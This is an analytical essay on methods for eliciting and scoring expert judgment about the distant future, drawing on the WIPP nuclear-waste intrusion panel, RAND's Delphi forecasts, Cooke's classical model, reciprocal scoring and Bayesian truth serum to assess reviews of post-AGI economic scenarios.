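*Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes an unusually careful selection of experts. Sandia asked professional societies, government agencies and public-interest groups for names and received 126 nominations. Seventy nominees applied in time. An oceanographer, a geologist and Hora (a decision analyst) chose 16 of them for their expertise, impartiality and lack of a stake in the result.

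Because the question crossed many disciplines, the organisers formed four mixed teams. The Boston team had a futurist, a lawyer, a sociologist and a physicist. The Southwest team had a geographer, a decision analyst, a physical scientist turned social scientist, and an astrophysicist who also wrote science fiction. The other two were Washington teams, A and B.

The experts first met in Albuquerque. Over three days they heard about WIPP's geology and regulations, practised expressing their beliefs as probabilities, and toured the site. They then had two months to study the problem, and each was expected to spend about two weeks on it. At a second meeting, specialists in decision analysis questioned each team and recorded its probabilities.

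Each team chose its own way to divide the problem. The Southwest team thought it 99.9% likely that the United States would lose political control of the site at some point. After that, technology might advance steadily (47.5%), decline (8.75%), or collapse and recover in a "seesaw" pattern (43.75%). The team's average probabilities of intrusion in these three futures were 2%, 11.3% and 13.8%, so the total was

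$$0.475 \times 0.02 + 0.0875 \times 0.113 + 0.4375 \times 0.138 \approx 0.08$$

The seesaw future supplies three-quarters of this risk, because people in it forget about the waste and later regain the ability to drill.

The Boston team worked backwards from ways of disturbing the waste. It thought, for instance, that if people remembered WIPP as a myth rather than forgetting it completely, archaeologists would be fifty times as likely to dig there. Washington A imagined four futures that differed mainly in how people used natural resources, and Washington B combined assumptions about wealth and technology, government control, climate and prices.

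The table shows each team's probability that people would drill or excavate into the waste at least once in 10,000 years. The Boston and Washington B figures cover only drilling for oil and gas.

| Team | Starting point | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Ways to disturb the waste | 3.7% |
| Southwest | Political control and the course of technology | 6.9% |
| Washington A | Society's use of resources | 20.2% |
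| Washington B | Combinations of four social and physical conditions | 1.0% |

The highest figure is 20 times the lowest. Hora and colleagues declined to combine the teams' results, because the teams had defined intrusion differently.

Members of the same team agreed much more. On the Southwest team, the highest median estimate was about seven times the lowest. Two members of Washington A gave identical probabilities for all four futures (21%, 18%, 11% and 50%) and for intrusion in each of them. The interviewer asked each person separately, but they had spent two months developing the same framework. If Sandia had hired only this team, it would have had little idea how far equally qualified people could differ. The organiser of a scenario review could also use several small teams and let each decide how to break up the scenario.

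### Disciplines or general reasoning?

The published tables identify team members only by a number or letter, so readers can't check, for example, whether the sociologist was better informed about society than the physicist. But some of the reasoning clearly came from specialists. Bernard Cohen, the Boston physicist, described how the waste might stop mattering, for example if scientists found that low-level radiation was harmless. Washington B admitted that it didn't know how often water wells need replacing and asked Sandia's technical staff for the figure, which fits Klein's view that good experts decline questions outside their competence.

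The most important social judgements were more ordinary. The Southwest team based its 99.9% on the observation that governments rarely last for thousands of years, which most educated people could have made. To choose probabilities for its four futures, Washington A had to predict people's values and political will, which Hora and colleagues call "an exceedingly difficult task".

The Boston team had more trouble with wells for injecting industrial waste into the ground. Sandia had forgotten to collect enough information about these, so it asked the team by post how many such wells people would drill per square mile every 1,000 years. The three members who replied answered 2, 0.01 and 10 for a heavily industrialised region more than 3,000 years from now. The highest answer was a thousand times the lowest, and nobody gave reasons. None of the team's four members was a drilling engineer, but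 an engineer would also have had little evidence to work from.

Splitting the question into separate futures also caused confusion. One member of Washington A first put the chance of intrusion at 7%, but his answers about the separate futures implied 70%. He explained that the 7% assumed guards or other active controls, while the other answers assumed none. Yet he expected these controls to disappear within 2,000 years. If the risk without controls were spread evenly over 10,000 years, the chance of intrusion in the last 8,000 would be 62%. His two answers are compatible only if nearly all the danger comes in the first 2,000 years.

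Outsiders can find mistakes like this without knowing anything about the future. Another is in the calculation for Washington B, which gave a 34% chance of drilling in the area within 200 years and a 20% chance that the government would fail to keep drillers away from the waste. Multiplying these gives 6.8%, but at one point Hora and colleagues use 27.2%, apparently because they multiplied by the 80% chance that the government would succeed. The same error seems to explain their summary's figure of 0.93 boreholes per square mile, which should be about a quarter as large. Their final table has the right result, but nobody can check the 20% estimate itself with arithmetic.

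Hora and colleagues thought the panel's descriptions of possible futures and intrusions were probably more valuable than its numbers. That seems right, because a lawyer or a physicist may think of a danger that others have missed, and the designers can then prepare for it without agreeing on its probability.

### A rule instead of a forecast

Sandia wanted the judgements for safety calculations and for the design of warning markers, which a later panel considered. *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments* describes how the analysts combined judgements about future societies with the chances that markers would survive and deter people, and obtained an intrusion rate that changed over time. Two of the four futures teams had also suggested that the government consider having no markers, because a monument might attract curious people.

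The regulations treated exploratory drilling as the worst case, so the safety calculations could ignore anything more severe, including the panel's ideas about deep mining and tunnelling machines.

In 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency issued new rules for WIPP that required analysts to assume that society would stay as it was and that deep drilling would continue at the region's average rate over the previous century. The Boston team had started from a historical rate of 83 boreholes per square mile per 10,000 years, but it expected drilling to stop after about 300 years, for a total of 0.86. Drilling at the historical rate for all 10,000 years would produce nearly a hundred times as many holes.

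This assumption is a sensible basis for a safety decision, even though it is almost certainly wrong as a forecast, since nobody expects New Mexico to look the same in the year 12,000. If the repository is safe with 80 boreholes per square mile, it is also safe with one, and the government doesn't have to defend anyone's opinion about the politics of the distant future.

The main criticism of such panels is that their probabilities have no scientific basis. A National Research Council committee took this view in 1995 when it advised on a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It concluded that science could not support a prediction of the chance of human intrusion over 10,000 years, and recommended working out what would happen if someone did drill into the waste. *Assessing the Probability of Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (2001), a study of two other waste sites in Nevada, likewise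 says that ordinary research can do little to reduce uncertainty about the values and practices of future societies, but treats this as a reason to ask experts for probabilities. The committee's approach is better when a decision doesn't require a probability. When someone has to choose between expensive precautions, refusing to estimate the risk may only mean that they rely on an unstated guess.

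### RAND's questionnaires

Theodore Gordon, the futurist on the Boston team, had helped run a broader exercise a quarter of a century earlier. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes how the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked six panels about the next 50 years. The panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Of about 150 people approached, 82 took part, about half of them RAND staff or consultants.

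RAND used the Delphi method, which the Centre for Future Generations later adapted for its AI scenarios. In the original version, experts answer questionnaires separately and never debate face to face. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers, often with some of the reasons. The answers are anonymous, which is supposed to stop people from deferring to a famous colleague or defending an opinion just because they stated it publicly.

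The science panel went through four rounds. First its members suggested breakthroughs, which the organisers turned into a list of 49. Next the members estimated when each breakthrough would happen, and the organisers calculated the date by which each member gave it a 50% chance. In the last two rounds, the panel saw where most answers lay, and members who disagreed could explain why.

Panel members estimated when the use of drugs to change people's personalities would become widespread. Their median date moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. But the organisers had reworded the question to specify socially accepted drugs other than narcotics and alcohol, and the panel's membership had partly changed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 67-year shift came from persuasion. The forecast is also hard to score, because doctors were already prescribing huge quantities of tranquillisers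 in the 1960s.

Some of the other forecasts are easier to compare with what happened:

| Forecast | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | Achieved in 1969 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No commercial fusion power station yet |
| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | No machine was close in 1990; AI models that can read and answer such tests date from the 2020s |
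| A direct link with a computer that extends a person's intelligence | 2010 (automation panel), 2020 (science panel) | Implants let some paralysed people control computers, but don't make anyone more intelligent |
| International agreements that use the wealth from automation to guarantee everyone an economic minimum | 2024 | None |

Gordon and Helmer also expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984. They listed electronic home delivery of newspapers as a possible feature of 2100, but many people were reading newspapers online before 2000. These examples are too few to score accuracy properly, and many of the other forecasts are worded so vaguely that they would be hard to judge.

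Population is a fairer test, because the forecasts were numerical. The panel expected about 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, but the actual figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. Extending the growth rate of the early 1960s, roughly 2% a year, would have given about 4.7 and 6.4 billion, which is closer in both cases. Tetlock's experts were also less accurate than a similar rule. The rule fails over a longer period, giving more than 10 billion for 2024 when the actual population was about 8.2 billion. The panel was right that growth would slow but expected this much too soon. It forecast 8 billion people for 2100, a figure the world reached in 2022.

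### Automation and jobs in 1964

The automation panel's questions were the closest to those in a post-AGI scenario. Its median forecast was that automated office work and services would displace a quarter of the workforce by the mid-to-late 1970s. Nearly all members considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, but the majority thought governments could prevent the worst of it. Gordon and Helmer wrote that earning a living "may no longer be a necessity but a privilege".

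Computers took over much clerical work, but total employment in the United States grew by more than 40% between 1964 and 1979, so new jobs outnumbered the ones lost. The panel had overestimated what machines would be able to do, as its forecast of the IQ test also suggests. Its record is therefore weak evidence about what happens when machines can do most jobs. An economist can use it as a reason to distrust forecast dates, but not as proof that new jobs will always appear.

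The panel also rated ten remedies for unemployment, such as retraining, a 20% shorter working week, and laws to protect household jobs from automation. Members tended to consider the same remedies effective, desirable and probable. Governments sometimes adopt policies because they work, which would explain part of this. But members may also have thought a policy likely because they liked it, and a reviewer who approves of universal dividends could similarly overestimate the chance of having them in 2050.

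### Can Delphi manufacture agreement?

The RAND experts' answers moved closer together as the questions were repeated. The range covering the middle half of the group typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width between the first and last answers. This would be welcome if the experts had learned from each other's reasons, but they may also have moved towards the median simply because it was the group's middle answer.

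The RAND procedure made it easier to agree with the majority than to disagree, because only those who disagreed had to explain themselves. After the second round, the science panel had no adequate consensus on 39 of its 49 items. Gordon and Helmer pursued only 17 of these and dropped the rest. They acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether opinions on the dropped questions would have converged, and that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority views.

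In 1974 Harold Sackman, a psychologist at RAND, attacked the Delphi method in *Delphi Assessment*. He compared Delphi studies with psychologists' standards for questionnaires and found vague questions, loose definitions of expertise and hardly any tests of reliability. He argued that the feedback pressed people to conform and that organisers then presented the result as expert consensus. He thought anonymity made this worse because nobody had to answer for a careless forecast. He wanted institutions to stop using conventional Delphi until research had shown that it was sound.

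Peter Goldschmidt replied that Sackman had confused badly run Delphi studies with the method itself. Joseph Coates thought Sackman had missed the point, since people use Delphi to deliberate on questions where ordinary scientific evidence is unavailable. Goldschmidt's reply is convincing about vague questions, which a careful organiser can rewrite, but less so about conformity, because showing people the group's answer is essential to the method. Coates's defence is reasonable if readers use the results to think about a problem, but many will just want the median date.

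Later experiments give Delphi some support. In a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of separate opinions in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Many of these studies asked general-knowledge questions, often of students. Feedback can help with such questions because people who know the answer tend to keep it, while those who are guessing move towards it. In a panel on life in 2050, the organiser cannot tell whether the people who refuse to move know more than the rest or are only more stubborn.

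*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 defence of such studies, proposes judging forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. Delphi can help, since rewording a question removes disagreements that were only about its meaning. The RAND panels at least expressed more uncertainty about more distant events. For an event with a median date $x$ years away, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about $2x/3$ to $5x/3$ years ahead. If a panel in 2026 followed the same pattern and gave a median of 2050, half of the experts would answer between 2042 and 2066, and the other half would fall outside that range.

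### From one hole in the ground to a whole society

Like reviewers of post-AGI scenarios, members of the WIPP and RAND panels had no experience of the societies they were judging and would get no useful feedback, but people wanted to base decisions on their answers.

But the WIPP question was far narrower. It asked whether people would disturb one small patch of salt, and the answer could be the same for very different societies. The Boston and Washington B teams both expected drilling for oil and gas to end within 300 to 500 years, so for this kind of intrusion they could ignore most of the next 10,000 years of social change. A reviewer of the 2050 scenario can't do that, because the scenario is about wages, voting and property.

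Regulators also knew that assuming more boreholes was cautious, because more boreholes meant more danger. In post-AGI scenarios, it is rarely clear which assumption is cautious. A government that expects wages to disappear might raise taxes now to build a public fund that could pay everyone a dividend. If wages survive, it will have taxed people heavily for little reason. But if it assumes wages will survive and they don't, millions may have no income. Officials can prepare for both possibilities, but they still have to decide how much to spend on each.

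Nuclear waste will also stay equally radioactive whatever the experts predict, whereas a forecast about society can change what people do. Gordon and Helmer showed that a forecaster can allow for this, at least in principle. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of an event after someone announces that its probability is $x$. A consistent forecast is a number $x_0$ for which

$$f(x_0) = x_0$$

Suppose the chance of mass poverty after AGI is 40% if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 percentage points in a published forecast scare governments into measures that lower the chance by 5 points. If the published forecast is $x$, the chance of mass poverty is then $f(x) = 0.4 - 0.5x$. The consistent forecast, where $f(x) = x$, is about 27%. To find it, the forecaster has to know how strongly governments would react to her number, which may be harder to predict than the poverty itself.

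## Ways to score reviewers when the outcome is not available

The organisers of the WIPP and RAND panels could not tell which of their experts to trust most. Several methods are meant to score experts before anyone knows the answers. Some test the experts on other questions with known answers, while others only compare the experts with each other.

A scoring method can encourage people to report what they believe without showing whether they are right. Cooke (2022) writes in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that "rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality". In his example, an expert gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses. Under ordinary scoring rules, a 50% forecast earns the same score whether the coin lands heads or tails, so her total is the same for 50 heads as for 100. Yet 100 heads would show that she was badly wrong about the coin.

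### Cooke's test questions

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method he calls the classical model, which Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. Experts answer the questions the organiser cares about, along with test questions from their field. The organiser knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

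For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high number. She should think that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. The three numbers create four intervals. If she judges her own uncertainty well, the true values should fall into them in the proportions $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. If the actual proportions over $M$ test questions are $s$, her calibration score is

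$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2M\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a standard statistical distribution. $C$ is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

An expert who knows very little can still be well calibrated if she gives wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. Let $r_k$ be the share of the whole range of possible answers that lies in each of her four intervals. Her informativeness on a question is

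$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

and the analyst averages this over the questions. Her weight is then proportional to

$$w = \begin{cases} C \times I & \text{if } C \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } C < \alpha \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a cut-off, often 0.05 or 0.01.

Suppose two economists answer ten test questions about percentages. On a typical question, the cautious one answers 30, 50 and 70, and the bold one answers 40, 50 and 60.

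| | Cautious economist | Bold economist |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Informativeness | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.002 |

The bold economist's ranges are half as wide, but six of the ten true values fall outside them. The cautious economist gets more than 99% of the weight, or all of it with a cut-off of 0.05.

Such differences are common. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts, on subjects including food poisoning and melting ice sheets. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

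The best test of the weights would be to wait for the answers to the questions the organisers cared about, but Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, note that this is rarely possible. So Cooke and colleagues set the weights using about 80% of each study's test questions and scored the resulting panel on the rest. That panel beat one with equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. It did better because its ranges were narrower, though its calibration was slightly worse.

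To check whether the low-scoring experts had merely been unlucky, they also randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were only noise, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. This is good evidence that some experts were consistently better than others on the day, but weaker evidence of a lasting skill, because an expert who was tired all afternoon would also look consistently bad.

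An organiser without test questions can still use part of the method by combining judges' full ranges with equal weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, but the average of the experts' middle numbers was 533. Combining their ranges with equal weights produced a middle value close to 200. Across all the studies, averaging middle numbers typically gave an error 1.46 times as large as combining ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with Cooke's weights. Contest organisers who average their judges' best guesses about 2050 are therefore using the least accurate of these three methods.

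### What could stand in for 2050?

Hanea and Nane rank test questions by how close they are to the real subject and by whether the answer already exists. Here are their four types, applied to the claim that world output grows 20% a year in 2050:

| Type of test question | Their rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, answer still to come | Most desirable | None without a post-AGI economy |
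| Same subject, answer already exists | Reasonably desirable | None, for the same reason |
| Related subject, answer still to come | Reasonably desirable | How much electricity will data centres use next year? |
| Related subject, answer already exists | Last resort | How fast did a given country grow in the third year of its oil boom? |

They warn that nobody yet knows how well experts extrapolate to related subjects, and see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. In one example, researchers had no data on a parasite in one species of oyster, so they asked about the same parasite in a different species. Going from questions about next year's data centres to questions about the economy of 2050 is a much larger extrapolation.

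At least one panel has already tried something similar, in a study Cooke lists as "GDP2300", with nine experts and 11 test questions. His weights raised the panel's calibration score from 0.37 to 0.71 and made its answers about two and a half times as informative. But these scores come from the same 11 questions used to set the weights, and they don't measure the accuracy of the panel's forecasts of output in 2300.

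The choice of test questions can also decide the result. Questions about growth in ordinary years favour an economist who gives narrow ranges around 3%. Suppose she earns 99% of the weight and a colleague earns the other 1%. If she gives growth of 20% in 2050 almost no chance and the colleague gives it 10%, the panel's answer will be about 0.1%. The organiser will seem to have a scientific reason for ignoring the colleague.

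A fairer set would include abrupt changes, such as oil booms, currency collapses and jumps in scores on new AI benchmarks. An economist who sensibly widens her ranges for these shows that she notices when the past is a poor guide, which is useful to know even though it doesn't show whether she is right about 2050.

### Predicting another panel

Reciprocal scoring needs no test questions. An organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each group expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for both to give.

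Forecasters rewarded for matching each other can also settle on an answer that took little or no work. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once all three have settled on the same answer, none of them gains by changing it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, and expect hard work to lead everyone to the same number, they have to work hard too in order to match her.

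To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to compete on accuracy, compete on closeness to a panel of 17 superforecasters, or enter a random draw. On a scale where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the superforecasters, and −0.34 for those in the draw. When the researchers scored whole ranges instead of middle values, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better than rewarding closeness to the superforecasters.

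This is encouraging, but the superforecasters were themselves competing for accuracy prizes, so the reciprocal group was predicting a panel whose forecasts would be scored against real outcomes within weeks. Two panels that predict each other's views of 2050 would have no such check.

A second study was closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies. The teams couldn't communicate, but they ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the forecasters' top-ranked policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

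The forecasters also predicted total deaths assuming no sudden change in policy, and Karger and colleagues could check those predictions. The median forecast was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and about 317,000 for only the first nine months of 2021. The teams' agreement on which policies worked best did not reveal that their central forecasts of deaths were much too low for both years.

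Reciprocal scoring can encourage conformity. RAND's Delphi method showed people the group's answer and left them free to ignore it, whereas reciprocal scoring rewards them for matching a group's answer. In the Covid study, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, though the average difference was only about 15%.

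A simple version of Karger and colleagues' own model shows when this becomes serious. Let $t$ be a forecaster's honest estimate and $m$ the answer she expects from the others. If she gives weight $a$ to being right and weight $b$ to matching them, her best report is

$$f = \frac{at + bm}{a + b}$$

In the model, each reviewer has equally good information and expects the others to agree with her on average. Then $m$ equals $t$, and she reports her honest estimate. But McCluskey forecast growth of 32% a year, while the typical superforecaster forecast 2.5%. If he expected the others to report 2.5%, and matching them mattered four times as much to him as being right, he would report 8.4%. A larger prize would push his answer closer to 2.5%, and the panel's organiser might never learn that he disagreed.

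Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to address a related problem, private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that people recognise as important once they see them, but not with McCluskey's argument about robots building robots, which was available to everyone.

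*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) nevertheless proposes reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for judging the quality of questions and explanations. The method seems most promising for faults that any careful reader would find. A reviewer has good reason to check a scenario's sums if she expects the other panel to notice, for example, that its firms spend their profits twice.

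### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The psychologist Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum tries to protect people who hold minority opinions. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. An answer scores well if more people choose it than respondents predicted. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, give the formula for person $i$ who chooses answer $j$:

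$$\text{score}_i = \ln\frac{\bar{x}_j}{\bar{y}_j} + \sum_k \bar{x}_k \ln\frac{P_{ik}}{\bar{x}_k}$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who choose answer $k$, $P_{ik}$ is the share that person $i$ predicted, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that answer. The sum at the end rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers.

Suppose 100 reviewers say whether it is plausible that most people will live on dividends in 2050. Thirty say yes, and each of them predicts that 25% of the reviewers will say yes. The other 70 say no, and each of them predicts that 10% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 13%, and for "no" it is 85%.

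| Answer | Share who chose it | Mean prediction | Score for the answer | Score for predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 13% | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| No | 70% | 85% | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.35 |

The minority wins because it was larger than people expected. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion tend to think it more widespread than others do. A reviewer who believes the answer is yes will therefore expect the others to underestimate how many people agree with her. She can then expect to score best by saying yes, even if she knows she is in the minority.

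Frank and colleagues tested the truth serum with thousands of people online. In one experiment, participants flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports should produce 50% tails. Participants reported 43% tails without the truth serum, and 47% when the researchers announced that an algorithm would assess their honesty and promised a bonus to the top third.

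The announcement itself may have caused much of the effect. Participants did not know how the algorithm calculated their scores, and in a similar experiment with dice, showing people the score for each answer did not significantly improve results over merely telling them about the algorithm.

A more basic limit is that honest reviewers can still be wrong. Someone who has just flipped a coin knows how it landed, so an honest report gives the researcher the truth, but a reviewer's honest report about dividends in 2050 reveals only her view. The 30 reviewers who said yes might know something about public funds that the others don't, or they might all have been misled by the same book.

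Prelec and colleagues have also used surprisingly common answers to pick out the truth. Many Americans say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most others to say yes, so "no" turns out to be more common than predicted. This works because some people know the answer and understand the usual mistake, but nobody can be in that position for the 2050 scenario.

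One changed vote can also easily reverse the scores in a small panel. With nine judges, it moves an answer's share by 11 percentage points.

### When a forecast about people becomes a forecast about AI

When a method asks reviewers to predict each other's answers, readers may also mistake the predictions for the reviewers' own views. This happened with FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to Yarrow Bouchard (2025), who first noticed the mistake, the question was "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, but FRI's report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

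The two numbers can be very different, as the blogger titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. To adapt titotal's example, suppose an expert does think that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 0.36$$

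so she should answer 36%. With the same assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% would correspond to only a 4% chance of rapid progress.

An answer of 50% is just as ambiguous. One expert might give it because she thinks rapid progress has an even chance and the panel will be unanimous either way. Another might give it because he thinks the panel will split at random whether or not progress is rapid.

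Nobody knows how many respondents answered the question as written. The description of the three scenarios was more than three pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question. A footnote in the report gave yet another version of it, the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. titotal reasonably concludes that if even the report mixed up the versions, many respondents probably did too. The 23% may be close to the experts' real probability, but only to the extent that they answered a different question from the one they were given.

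FRI corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the design on the grounds that a direct question about rapid progress might never resolve, because people could still disagree in 2030 about which scenario had come true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of FRI added that even a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens gives useful information, since he still has to predict what his colleagues will say. Karger also said that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

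These are good reasons to ask about the panel, but not to leave out the direct question. titotal suggests asking experts first for their own probability, then for how they think the panel will vote. Organisers could score the second answer in 2030 and publish the first as an opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes a later round with a question on timelines for a rapid-progress scenario, which is closer to what most readers wanted to know.

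### Naming the evidence in advance

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea and used it in a dispute with Matthew Killingsworth. Kahneman and Angus Deaton had found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000, while Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. With Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party, Kahneman and Killingsworth (2023) reanalysed the data and found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people.

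They could agree because the data existed. But a good test doesn't always produce agreement. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed on predictions before a large study of brain activity, published in 2025. The results contradicted some predictions of each theory, but neither side gave up its theory. In FRI's eight-week project on AI risk, where the decisive data would not exist for decades, the two sides came to understand each other well but barely changed their estimates.

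Reviewing a scenario claim by claim is a more modest version of the same idea. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong (1994) tested whether people estimate a quantity more accurately when they split it into parts, using problems with known answers and 280 participants. Splitting improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often made other estimates worse. The growth rate in the 2050 scenario is extreme and uncertain. But MacGregor and Armstrong's participants knew something about the parts, whereas a reviewer may know no more about machine ownership in 2050 than about dividends.

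Claim-by-claim review has another advantage, which is that an organiser can check some of the answers immediately. Suppose a reviewer gives a 20% chance that most people will live on dividends in 2050. She says she would raise this to 40% if three rich countries set up funds that pay every adult by 2030, and she gives that a 10% chance. If $q$ is her probability should the funds not appear, consistency requires

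$$0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times q = 0.2$$

so $q$ must be about 17.8%. If she insists that the absence of such funds would leave her at 20%, she has contradicted herself, and the organiser can ask her to think again.

By 2030 the organiser can also score her 10% forecast about the funds. If she and a colleague disagree about dividends because they have different expectations of what governments will do, one of them may have to change their mind once the outcome is known. But if both expect the funds and disagree about whether governments would keep paying once they no longer needed their citizens' work, the funds could appear on schedule without settling the disagreement.
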